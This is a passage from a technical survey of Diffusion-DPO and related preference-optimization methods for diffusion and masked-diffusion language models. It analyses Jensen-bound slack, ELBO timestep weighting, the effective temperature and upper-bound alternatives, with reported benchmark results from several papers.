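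*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the preference model. Its method, DDSPO, uses two guide networks, one for good behavior and one for bad, and trains on the noise they predict instead of the noise added to the winner and loser. The guides can be two copies of the model, one fine-tuned on winners and the other on losers, or the pretrained model itself, given the full prompt for good behavior and a damaged prompt for bad. Kim and colleagues describe Diffusion-DPO as the special case in which the training targets come from the forward process and the finished image.

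The DDSPO paper compares DDSPO with Diffusion-DPO by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method on the same pairs, generated from full prompts and from prompts with 40 to 70% of the tokens removed. On GenEval, which tests how well images follow their prompts, the base model scored 0.425, Diffusion-DPO 0.484 and DDSPO 0.505. On T2I-CompBench, a similar test, the paper reports 0.382 for DDSPO in one table and 0.372 in another, and the lower figure would tie with Diffusion-DPO. With human labels from Pick-a-Pic, DDSPO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 (21.50 vs. 21.34) and SDXL (22.71 vs. 22.61). SPO scored 21.41 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 23.11 on SDXL, where it was the highest of the three.

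These results fit the objection to inherited labels, but other differences between the methods could also explain them. In the GenEval comparison there are no human labels to inherit, and DDSPO uses the damaged prompt during training while Diffusion-DPO does not. With Pick-a-Pic, the guides train on winners and losers at every noise level, so they inherit the label too. A predicted target also varies less than fresh random noise, which by itself reduces the variance of $u$ and the slack in the Jensen bound. SPO's lead on SDXL is better evidence for judging steps separately, though SPO also differs from Diffusion-DPO in its training images.

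### Keeping the average inside

The alternative is to keep the average inside the logistic function and estimate it with more than one sample. With $n$ independent samples, the expected loss is still an upper bound on the target loss, by Jensen's inequality, but the gap shrinks roughly as $1/n$. For the pair with margins of 2.5 and −1.5, the target loss is 0.474, and the expected loss falls from 0.890 with one sample to 0.682 with two, 0.583 with four and 0.530 with eight.

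Zhu and colleagues do this for the masked diffusion language model LLaDA, and call the method variance-reduced preference optimization. Their theorem bounds the bias by the standard deviation of the estimated margin, which includes the factor $\beta$, averaged over pairs. It bounds the variance of the loss from sampling by four times the variance of that estimate. The lemma before the theorem omits the loss's minus sign, so the bound is informative only about the size of the bias. For the two-level example with one draw, the theorem bounds the bias by 2, while the limit of an eighth of the variance is 0.5. The theorem gives the tighter bound only when the standard deviation exceeds 8. Either way, reducing the variance of the margin estimate reduces the bias.

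Their method does this in three ways:

- It uses eight samples for each ELBO instead of one.
- It gives each sample its own noise level, which for LLaDA means its own proportion of masked words. If the variance between noise levels is 9 and the variance within a level is 1, four samples at one level leave a variance of 9 + ¼ = 9.25, and four samples at separate levels leave 10/4 = 2.5.
- It evaluates the policy and the reference model on the same masked texts. The two models are similar, so their errors are too, and much of the randomness disappears when one ELBO is subtracted from the other. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

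Diffusion-DPO already has the third of these, because both models see the same noisy image.

The resulting model, LLaDA 1.5, was trained in one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. Zhu and colleagues also varied the sampling and got the results below. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and Arena-Hard contains open-ended requests.

| Samples per ELBO | Variance of margin estimate | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
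| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA before preference training | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4, all at one noise level | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4, separate samples for the two models | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

The row with one sample is the closest thing in the literature covered here to a test of the Jensen step, because averaging inside or outside the logistic function gives the same result when there is only one sample. Going from one sample to eight raised GSM8K by 3.2 points, about twice the gain from one sample. If the variance inside the logistic function is 1.0, the Jensen gap is at most 0.125. With a variance of 44 the limit is 5.5, but the actual gap was probably far smaller. With one sample, the loss had a variance of only 0.087, so most of the variation must have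 been where the logistic loss is nearly flat, on pairs the model already ranked correctly by a wide margin.

It's not clear that the slack explains the improvement, because using eight samples also makes the gradient less noisy and takes eight times the computation. A fair test would spend the same computation on eight samples per pair but take the average outside the logistic function, which would reduce the gradient noise without changing the slack. The table does not include such a run. The last row also fits poorly with an explanation based on slack. Its margin estimates are almost all noise, with a standard deviation of 47, yet this run beat the single-sample run on eight of nine benchmarks and had the best Arena-Hard score of all. Its gradient variance was 10.6, slightly below the single-sample run's 13.0, so gradient noise explains the results somewhat better than margin variance does.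 Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate samples may expose the model to more varied data.

The variances warrant some caution. For a fixed model, averaging four samples at separate noise levels should give a quarter of the variance of one sample, or 11, but the table lists 2.2. Presumably either the estimates came from differently trained models or a few very large values dominated the one-sample figure.

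Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did without the extra samples in *LLaDA2.0*, a later and much larger project. They trained masked diffusion language models of 16 and 100 billion parameters with DPO on 1.5 million pairs, at $\beta = 0.1$. Their formula has the average inside the logistic function, but they estimate each ELBO with a single sample of the noise level and the masking, so in practice they minimize the same kind of bound as Diffusion-DPO. The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 over their benchmarks, against 73.6 for a comparable conventional model. That score also reflects pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using a single sample, but it does show that a strong model can be trained with the looser bound.

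### The cost for image models

For LLaDA 1.5, using eight samples took about eight times the computation of single-sample preference training, which Zhu and colleagues put at less than 0.5% of the computation for pretraining. For an image model, eight samples would raise the number of network evaluations per pair from four to 32, and half of them would need gradients. Lu and colleagues reported 204.8 GPU hours for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and eight times that is about 1,640. A company training a large model could manage this, but it removes much of the appeal of a method that people use because it needs little computation.

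Part of this extra computation is avoidable. In the gradient of the original loss, $-\sigma(-\bar u)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla u]$, only the factor $\sigma(-\bar u)$ needs the average over noise levels, and computing it takes no backpropagation. A training step could estimate $\bar u$ from eight noise levels and backpropagate through just one of them. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, each pair would take the equivalent of 36 forward passes, compared with 64 for the full method and 8 for Diffusion-DPO. Some bias would remain, because $\sigma$ is nonlinear and eight samples do not determine $\bar u$ exactly. But all noise levels of a pair would have nearly the same weight, as they do when the average stays inside the logistic function.

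## From KL divergences to noise-prediction errors, and the timestep weights

After the Jensen step, the argument of the logistic function contains four KL divergences, one for each combination of image and model. Each compares the denoising step given the clean image, $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$, with the step the policy or the reference model takes without it. Both steps are Gaussian, so the divergences reduce to squared errors with almost no loss of accuracy. Practitioners then drop a factor from the result, which changes the objective more than the reduction does.

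### Four divergences become four errors

Take two Gaussians with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The logarithm of their density ratio at a point $x$ is $(\|x-m_2\|^2-\|x-m_1\|^2)/(2s^2)$. Averaged over draws from the first Gaussian, $\|x-m_1\|^2$ is $ds^2$ and $\|x-m_2\|^2$ is $ds^2+\|m_1-m_2\|^2$. The KL divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|m_1-m_2\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

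*Linear-DPO* (Li et al.) assumes that $q$, the policy and the reference model all have variance $g^2(t)$. This assumption is stronger than necessary, because only the policy and the reference model need to share a variance, and they do, since fine-tuning doesn't change it. The variance of $q$ is slightly smaller, but the mismatch adds the same amount to both models' KL divergences, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one from the other.

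The mean of $q$ has the same form as the model's mean, with the true noise in place of the network's estimate. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mu_q - \mu_\theta = \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{g^2(t)}{\sigma_t}\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\big).$$

Square this, divide by $2g^2(t)$, and the divergence is the denoising error times $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$. The factor $(\alpha_{t-1}/\alpha_t)^2$ also remains, but in the original DDPM noise schedule it lies between 1.0001 and 1.0204, and the small-step derivation ignores it. With all four divergences replaced, the scaled margin at one noise level is

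$$u = -\beta T\,\frac{g^2(t)}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\big[\Delta^w-\Delta^l\big],$$

where $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ are the changes in denoising error from the finished loss.

A substitution in the appendix of *Linear-DPO* looks like a further approximation but introduces no error. Li and colleagues first write the ideal step in terms of the score of the noisy images, the gradient of their log-density, which nobody can compute. They then replace it with the score conditioned on a known clean image $x_0$, which is $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. This is the correct score because the ideal step in the KL divergence is itself conditioned on $x_0$.

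The single pixel used earlier had a squared error of 0.04. At step 500 of the original schedule, this error contributes 0.0002 nats to the divergence. At step 10, the same error contributes 0.003 nats, about 14 times as much.

### What a constant weight changes

In practice that difference disappears because, as *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* notes, earlier work ignored the weighting schedule in the formula. The habit comes from pretraining, where dropping the weight improved DDPM's images. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) cites this precedent for its own preference training.

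The original schedule has 1,000 steps, and the variance added per step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The ELBO weights add up to about 9.8, so a constant weight of 0.0098 at every step has the same total. The last column compares that constant with the ELBO weight.

| Step $t$ | Variance added, $g^2(t)$ | Total noise variance, $\sigma_t^2$ | ELBO weight | Constant ÷ ELBO weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
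| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 | 0.074 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 350 | 0.0071 | 0.715 | 0.0049 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.921 | 0.0054 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0200 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Above step 100, the constant weight is within a factor of about two of the ELBO weight. Below step 100, the difference is large. The first ten steps carry 17% of the total ELBO weight and 1% of the constant weight. The respective shares are 20% and 9% for steps 11 to 100, 23% and 40% for steps 101 to 500, and 39% and 50% for the noisiest 500 steps.

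These ranges govern different things in the image. At step 10 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.044 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1, or about 6 of the 256 brightness levels. Anything larger is already visible through the noise, so the remaining steps decide only details that few people would notice. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, report that the designers of a weighting scheme called Min-SNR reasoned in the same way when they reduced the emphasis on small noise levels. Around step 100, with a standard deviation of 0.32, edges and textures are at stake. At step 500 the image accounts for only 8% of the variance of a pixel, which leaves layout and broad areas of color. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* likewise places the formation of semantic structure (which objects appear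 and where) in the noisiest steps, the first ones during generation. (The boundaries shift for models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on compressed images that have already lost some fine detail.)

A likelihood depends on every detail of an image, visible or not, so a constant weight may well be more sensible if the aim is to please people. But DPO uses log-probabilities because the optimal policy's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the reward up to a constant, not because people care about likelihoods.

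### Does the weighted sum still measure a log-ratio?

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that the ELBO coefficient is often a constant in practice, but they still interpret the resulting improvement in denoising error as a log-ratio, up to a positive scale factor. A constant weight would be harmless if it only changed the scale, because $\beta$ could absorb the factor.

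A Gaussian example shows that it does more. Suppose some feature of the images has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\tau$ under the reference model, and training shifts its mean. Assume perfect networks and small steps, so that there is no ELBO gap. Let $M_t$ be the share of the noisy feature's variance that comes from the image,

$$M_t = \frac{\alpha_t^2\tau^2}{\alpha_t^2\tau^2+\sigma_t^2}.$$

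The expected difference in denoising errors at step $t$ is then $2M_t(1-M_t)$ times the true margin. Weighted by the ELBO weights and summed over all steps, these differences equal the true margin. With a constant weight $w$, they sum to the true margin times $2w\sum_t M_t(1-M_t)$, a factor that depends on $\tau$. On the original schedule with $w = 0.0098$, the factor is 1.61 for a pixel with standard deviation 1, 0.41 for a fine detail with standard deviation 0.1, and 0.96 for the common brightness of 4,096 equally bright pixels.

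No single value of $\beta$ can correct for all three. Suppose training has changed two independent features, so that the winner leads by 2 nats in the fine feature and trails by 1 nat in the coarser one. The true margin is +1. The constant-weight margin is $0.41\times2-1.61\times1 = -0.79$, so the loss treats the pair as wrongly ranked. Someone who thinks the coarse feature matters more to people may prefer the constant-weight margin, but the weight then builds in an assumption about the reward, which DPO was supposed to learn from the labels.

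### Kingma and Gao's theorem

A weighted denoising loss can still have a likelihood interpretation, though of a different kind. Kingma and Gao compare an arbitrary weighting with the ELBO weighting. They describe noise levels by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\ell_t = \log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$, and write the loss for an image $x$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_w(x) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w(\ell_t)\left(-\frac{d\ell_t}{dt}\right)\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right].$$

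For the schedules considered so far, $-\tfrac12\,d\ell_t/dt$ equals $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$, so the ELBO corresponds to $w=1$. The weight $w$ therefore measures how much a loss emphasizes a noise level relative to the ELBO.

Their result concerns the ELBOs of noisy images. If we treat $x_t$ itself as the image whose probability we want, its ELBO contains only the denoising errors at noise levels above $t$. Averaging the ELBOs of copies of an image with different amounts of noise counts the error at a given noise level once for every copy cleaner than that level. Errors at high noise levels therefore appear in more of the ELBOs than errors at low ones, so in any such average $w$ never decreases as the noise increases.

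Kingma and Gao prove the converse by integration by parts. With $t$ running from 0 to 1 and $L(t;x)$ standing for the negative ELBO of the image noised to level $t$, averaged over the noise and up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_w(x) = \int_0^1\frac{dw}{dt}\,L(t;x)\,dt + w(\ell_0)\,L(0;x) + \text{const}.$$

If $w$ never falls as the noise increases, every coefficient is nonnegative, and the loss is an ELBO for training data that includes noisy copies of each image.

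Constant noise-prediction weighting doesn't meet the condition. Its $w$ is proportional to $\sigma_t^2/g^2(t)$, the inverse of the ELBO weight. On the original schedule, $w$ rises from 2 at step 1 to 203 around step 350, then falls to 100 at step 1,000. Kingma and Gao reach the same conclusion for the popular cosine schedule, where $w$ is highest when signal and noise are equal and falls off on both sides. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a third schedule, in which the square root of the added variance rises linearly and the variance goes from 0.00085 to 0.012. On that schedule $w$ peaks near step 425, so it fails the condition too.

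In the formula, the constant-weight loss on the original schedule gives a coefficient of 2 to the negative ELBO of the practically clean image, a total of 201 to those of images noised up to step 350, and a total of −103 to those of noisier images. The loss still penalizes errors at high noise levels, because the negative terms cancel only part of the weight that these errors receive through the ELBOs of cleaner images. But with negative coefficients, the loss is no longer an average of likelihood bounds, and only about 1% of the positive total applies to the clean image. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) rederives the theorem and discusses an extension to non-monotonic weightings.

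Even a monotonic weighting would not give DPO the margin it needs. The theorem is about the loss for single images, as in pretraining. Applied to a preference pair, it turns the surrogate margin into an average of surrogate margins for noisy images, so the loss treats the noisy winner as preferred to the noisy loser by as much as the clean one. This is the assumption about inherited labels again. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio of a noisy image is

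$$\log\frac{p^*(x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)} = \log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid x_t)}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\big] - \log Z.$$

This averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so reward gaps shrink. For the pixel with standard deviation 1 and a reward proportional to its value, the expected margin is $\alpha_t^2$ times the clean margin, or 90% of it at step 100, 29% at step 350 and 8% at step 500. A policy that has learned the right reward therefore has margins that are too small for the label at most noise levels, and minimizing the loss pushes them higher.

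### The usual β in nats

A constant weight also makes the temperature harder to interpret. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies a margin in nats, but the multiplier that appears in the final Diffusion-DPO loss applies to a difference of denoising errors. Li and colleagues object that 2,500 is far above language-model values, but comparing these values requires converting the units first.

Liu and colleagues write the Diffusion-DPO loss with a factor of $\beta/2$, and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* uses $\beta = 5{,}000$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the 2,500 is probably 5,000 after halving. The printed formulas contain squared norms, which are sums over all 16,384 numbers in a compressed image. The code for *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* almost certainly averages instead, because the paper plots denoising errors on a scale from 0 to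 0.8, and sums would run into the hundreds or thousands.

If so, a multiplier of 2,500 on the average is a multiplier of $2{,}500/16{,}384 = 0.153$ on the sum. In the derived loss the multiplier on the sum is $\beta T g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$. At step 500 of Stable Diffusion 1.5's schedule the ELBO weight is 0.0033, so with $T = 1{,}000$

$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \frac{0.153}{1{,}000\times 0.0033} \approx 0.046.$$

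If 2,500 is instead the setting before halving, the result is 0.023. Both values are below the 0.1 that Bie and colleagues used for their language models. In the earlier example, errors differing by 0.0003 gave a logistic argument of 0.75, and that difference corresponds to a margin of about 16 nats.

The numerical part of the objection therefore fails, because Diffusion-DPO's temperature is small by the standards of language models once both are in the same units. The volatility that Li and colleagues blame on the multiplier is real, but it arises because each training step takes the error at one random noise level and multiplies it by $T$, as if the other 999 noise levels gave the same error. This makes the estimated margin vary widely even at a modest $\beta$. The size of the multiplier also doesn't explain the tiny learning rates on its own, since an optimizer such as Adam divides each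 update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes any constant factor.

The conversion also shows a different problem, which is that the effective $\beta$ varies with the timestep. The same calculation gives 0.003 at step 10, 0.023 at step 100, 0.046 at step 500 and 0.025 at step 1,000. The effective $\beta$ also depends on image size. SDXL, at twice the width and height, has 65,536 numbers per compressed image, so the same setting gives a quarter of the effective $\beta$.

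A value of 0.046 constrains the policy only weakly to the reference model. At the optimum, a reward gap of 1 would correspond to a margin of 22 nats, which changes the relative probability of two images by a factor of about three billion. Trained models seem to stay much closer to the reference. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* finds that Diffusion-DPO diverges little from the pretrained model and changes its images only subtly. Reducing $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 should have weakened the constraint fivefold, but the PickScore barely changed, going from 21.36 to 21.26. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ lowered it to 19.75 and made the model much worse by every other measure too. In this range, small and limited updates probably keep the policy near its starting point more than the KL penalty does.

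### Constant and time-dependent weights for flow matching

The most direct comparison of weightings comes from video generation. Liu and colleagues adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow matching, where $x_t = (1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ for $t$ between 0 and 1 and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. They call the result Flow-DPO. An error in the velocity corresponds to an error in the noise through

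$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2 = (1-t)^2\,\|v-v_\theta\|^2.$$

Substituting this into the Diffusion-DPO loss gives a time-dependent multiplier, $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$. Liu and colleagues call this the direct derivation and compare it with a constant $\beta$.

But the derivation starts from a loss that already omits the ELBO weight. For flow matching, the ELBO weight on the noise error is $1/(t(1-t))$, so on the velocity error it is $(1-t)/t$. Li and colleagues derive a weight for flow matching that depends on how much random noise the sampler injects. For the memoryless amount, $g^2(t) = 2t/(1-t)$, their weight is also $(1-t)/t$. Halving or doubling the injected variance raises the weight by 12.5%.

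So Flow-DPO's experiment compares two weightings that both differ from the ELBO's. Each column in the table below gives the weight on the velocity error, scaled to 1 at $t = 0.5$.

| $t$ | ELBO, $(1-t)/t$ | Constant weight on the noise error, $(1-t)^2$ | Constant weight on the velocity error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.24 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1 |

A constant weight on the velocity error corresponds to a weight of $t/(1-t)$ relative to the ELBO. This weight always increases with the noise, so it satisfies Kingma and Gao's condition, and they list flow matching among the monotonic losses. The time-dependent version gives a weight of $t(1-t)$, which peaks at $t = 1/2$ and so does not satisfy the condition.

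Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an internal video model with both. They first trained a reward model, VideoReward, on human judgments of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, then used it to relabel the preference pairs. Each win rate below is the percentage of VideoGen-Eval prompts for which VideoReward scored the fine-tuned model's video above the pretrained model's. VBench is a separate benchmark.

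| Model | VBench total | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 83.19 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Flow-DPO, $\beta(1-t)^2$ | 80.90 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Flow-DPO, constant $\beta$ | 83.41 | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

The time-dependent version improved the look and motion of the videos but made them follow their prompts much less closely. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the scores went up while the videos developed visible faults. When they trained for text alignment alone, both versions improved alignment, but the constant version did better, with a win rate of 65.5% against 56.0% on the same prompts and 84.5% against 71.8% on difficult ones.

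At the same nominal $\beta$, the time-dependent multiplier is on average a third as large as the constant one, which could have made the comparison unfair. Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$ for the text-alignment task, and the constant version did better at every value they tested. VideoReward supplied both the labels and the win rates, which is a weakness, but the drop in the VBench score also favors the constant version.

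Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small $\beta_t$ at high noise levels, which relaxes the KL penalty there and lets the policy overfit. That follows if training runs to the optimum. Early in training, however, the policy learns less at those levels, because $\beta_t$ also multiplies the gradient. At $t = 0.9$ the gradient on the velocity error starts at a hundredth of its size near $t = 0$, so the model at first learns little about the steps that determine what a video shows. Weak learning of text alignment would produce similar results, and is perhaps the simpler explanation for a model that improves textures and motion at the expense of the prompt. Liu and colleagues also suggest that an uneven $\beta$ unbalances training, since one network has to serve all noise levels.

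*ColorFLUX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on colorizing old photographs, also adopts the constant weighting. It cites the finding for its flow-matching model but reports no comparison of the two weightings.

### Shifting the emphasis towards high noise

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* tries a different change on Stable Diffusion 1.5, drawing the noisiest steps more often during training and giving them a larger weight. The weight is $1 + \mathrm{norm}(1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)})$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and the normalized term adds at most about 1. The paper makes this change because it finds that the model's implicit rewards are smaller and agree with the labels less often at those steps. It tests the change alone and with its main proposal, updating the reference model during training. Automatic judges gave all the scores, and higher is better.

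| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 27.19 | 33.84 | 0.32 |
| With emphasis on high noise | 21.10 | 26.57 | 33.56 | 0.16 |
| With reference updates | 21.88 | 27.63 | 34.40 | 0.58 |
| With reference updates and more frequent high-noise steps | 21.82 | 27.71 | 34.39 | 0.64 |
| With reference updates, more frequent high-noise steps and larger weights | 21.93 | 27.84 | 34.42 | 0.65 |

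Emphasizing high noise made plain Diffusion-DPO worse on all four of these measures, but helped a little when combined with reference updates. The paper's explanation is that the model has to move further from its starting point before it can learn preferences at the noisiest steps. Another possibility is that the emphasis made plain Diffusion-DPO's training signal less reliable, since labels are often unreliable at those steps. Reweighting helped much less than updating the reference model, with gains of about 0.05 and 0.52 in PickScore respectively.

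Kingma and Gao's pretraining experiments also suggest that monotonicity alone does not determine image quality. They measured quality on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). A constant noise-prediction weight with the cosine schedule scored 1.85. Monotonic weights following a logistic curve scored between 1.68 and 1.94, depending on where the curve rose. With a different network design, EDM, the original non-monotonic weighting and a version made monotonic both scored 1.43. How much weight each noise level gets seems to matter at least as much as whether the total loss has an ELBO interpretation.

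None of these preference experiments includes the ELBO weight itself, although restoring it would take little work. Kingma and Gao show that the distribution from which training draws its noise levels can replace the weight. On the original schedule, training could therefore draw step $t$ with probability proportional to its ELBO weight and multiply the summed errors by the constant $9.8\,\beta$. The average argument of the logistic function would then be exactly $\beta$ times the surrogate margin. This would be better than drawing steps uniformly and multiplying the loss by $g^2(t)/(2\sigma_t^2)$, because the rare draws of the cleanest steps would have weights up to 50 times the average and make the margin estimate much noisier.

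In pretraining, that choice of distribution affects only the randomness of the gradient, but in the preference loss it also affects the size of the Jensen slack. Such a run would differ from ordinary Diffusion-DPO only in how often it samples each noise level, with 17% of draws coming from the ten cleanest steps instead of 1%, so it would isolate the effect of the missing weight.

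## What happens when training lowers the bound on the loser

Pretraining only raises the ELBO, whereas Diffusion-DPO raises the winner's ELBO and lowers the loser's. Lowering a lower bound achieves much less than raising one.

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability, so if training raises an image's ELBO to −3, the log-probability is at least −3. It may still have fallen, say from −1 to −2, if the gap between the two was large before training. That can't happen if the reference model has no gap, because its ELBO then equals its log-probability, and a policy whose ELBO is one nat higher has a log-probability at least one nat higher too. Lowering the ELBO only lowers the bound. The log-probability may fall, stay the same or rise, because the gap can make up any difference.

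In the earlier example with two routes, the model reached an image by route 1 with probability 0.08 and by route 2 with probability 0.02, and the forward process picked each route half the time. Suppose training changes the model's probabilities to 0.19 and 0.001. The image's probability almost doubles, from 0.10 to 0.191, but its ELBO falls from −2.53 to −3.59 because route 2 has become so unlikely. If this image is a loser, the fall in its ELBO reduces the surrogate loss, even though the model is now more likely to generate the image.

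### A decoder with its slope reversed

In the one-pixel model, the decoder's mean is $ax_1+b$, and the reference model has $a = 0.707$ and $b = 0$. Suppose the policy has the opposite slope, $a = -0.707$, and the same $b = 0$. Its images follow $\mathcal{N}(0,\,a^2+0.5)$. The variance is the same for either sign of $a$, so the policy and the reference model both produce a standard Gaussian, and every true log-ratio is 0.

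The surrogate evaluates both decoders on noisy versions drawn from $q$, whose mean is $0.707\,x_0$:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(x_0-0.707\,x_1)^2-(x_0+0.707\,x_1)^2\big] = -2x_0^2.$$

The difference is 0 for a winner at 0 and −2 for a loser at 1, so the surrogate margin is +2 nats, even though the policy produces exactly the same images as the reference model. The policy now reaches the image at 1 from noisy versions around −0.707, while the forward process puts them around +0.707. This mismatch gives the loser an ELBO gap of 2 nats, which accounts for the whole margin.

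Gradient descent can reach that point from the reference model. If we fix $b$ at 0 and train only $a$, using only this pair, the true margin is $1/(2a^2+1)-0.5$ and the surrogate margin is $0.75-1.414\,a+0.5\,a^2$.

| Slope $a$ | True margin | Surrogate margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.707 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.354 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| −0.354 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| −0.707 | 0 | 2.00 |
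| −1.414 | −0.30 | 3.75 |

For someone who prefers 0 to 1, this model is best at $a = 0$, where its images cluster most tightly around zero, but the surrogate margin keeps growing beyond that point. How far training goes depends on the labels. If 73.1% of them favor the image at 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, as in the first example of DPO, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 2. Training would then stop at the reversed decoder, where the loss indicates success even though the images have not changed.

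### Why the first steps are sound

The two margins in the table start out together, as they do for any reference model whose trajectory posterior matches $q$. Comparing the gradients shows what goes wrong later. Differentiate the integral for $p_\theta(x_0)$ and divide by $p_\theta(x_0)$, and the gradient of the log-probability becomes an average over the trajectory posterior. The gradient of the ELBO is the same average over $q$, since $q$ has no trainable parameters:

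$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T})\big].$$

The two gradients are equal when the two distributions are equal. Otherwise, the ELBO gradient weights the routes incorrectly. In the two-route example, the correct weights are the posterior probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, but the ELBO gradient uses 0.5 and 0.5. It therefore puts too much weight on making the rare route less likely, which widens the gap and hardly affects the image's probability.

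Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, bound the error in terms of the gap. The difference between the two gradients is the gradient of the gap $G_\theta$. If that gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, a step of size $1/L$ straight down the gap reduces it by at least $\|\nabla G_\theta\|^2/(2L)$. The gap can't go below zero, so

$$\|\nabla_\theta G_\theta(x_0)\| \le \sqrt{2L\,G_\theta(x_0)}.$$

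A gap of 0.01 nats therefore allows a tenth of the error that a gap of 1 nat allows. The direction of training becomes less reliable as the gap grows. In the one-pixel model, the derivatives of the true and surrogate margins with respect to $a$ are both −0.707 at the start. They are −0.91 and −1.06 at $a = 0.354$, and 0 and −1.41 at $a = 0$.

### Lowering a ceiling for rejected answers

Since lowering a lower bound on the loser's log-probability doesn't force the log-probability itself down, the natural alternative is to lower an upper bound. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) does this for masked diffusion language models trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training raises the log-probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers it for the others. SPG, short for sandwiched policy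 gradient, raises the ELBO for the above-average answers and lowers an evidence upper bound, or EUBO, for the rest.

An upper bound comes from applying Jensen's inequality to a convex function instead of the logarithm. Let $W = p_\theta(x_{0:T})/q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$, whose average over $q$ is exactly $p_\theta(x_0)$. Raising a number to a power $k\ge1$ is convex, so

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \;\le\; \frac1k\log\mathbb{E}_q\big[W^k\big] =: \mathrm{EUBO}_\theta(x_0).$$

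With $k = 1$, this upper bound equals the log-probability. In the two-route example with $k = 2$, the bound rises from −2.15 to −1.31 when the route probabilities change to 0.19 and 0.001. Training to lower this bound would have avoided the change.

For text, averaging $W^k$ over complete masking sequences is impractical. Wang and colleagues use the structure of masking to derive a bound with a separate term for each word:

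$$\frac1k\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{t,x_t}\big[h(t)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{word } i\text{ is masked})\;p_\theta(x_i\mid x_t)^k\big] + C,$$

where $h(t)$ is a weight from the masking schedule. The ELBO has nearly the same form, with the logarithm inside the average.

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the model, so it drops out of the gradient. But for 256 tokens, 128 evenly spaced masking steps and $k = 1.5$, it exceeds 200,000 nats. Lowering an upper bound this loose by a few nats doesn't force the log-probability down any more than lowering the ELBO does, so any advantage SPG has must come from the direction of its gradient.

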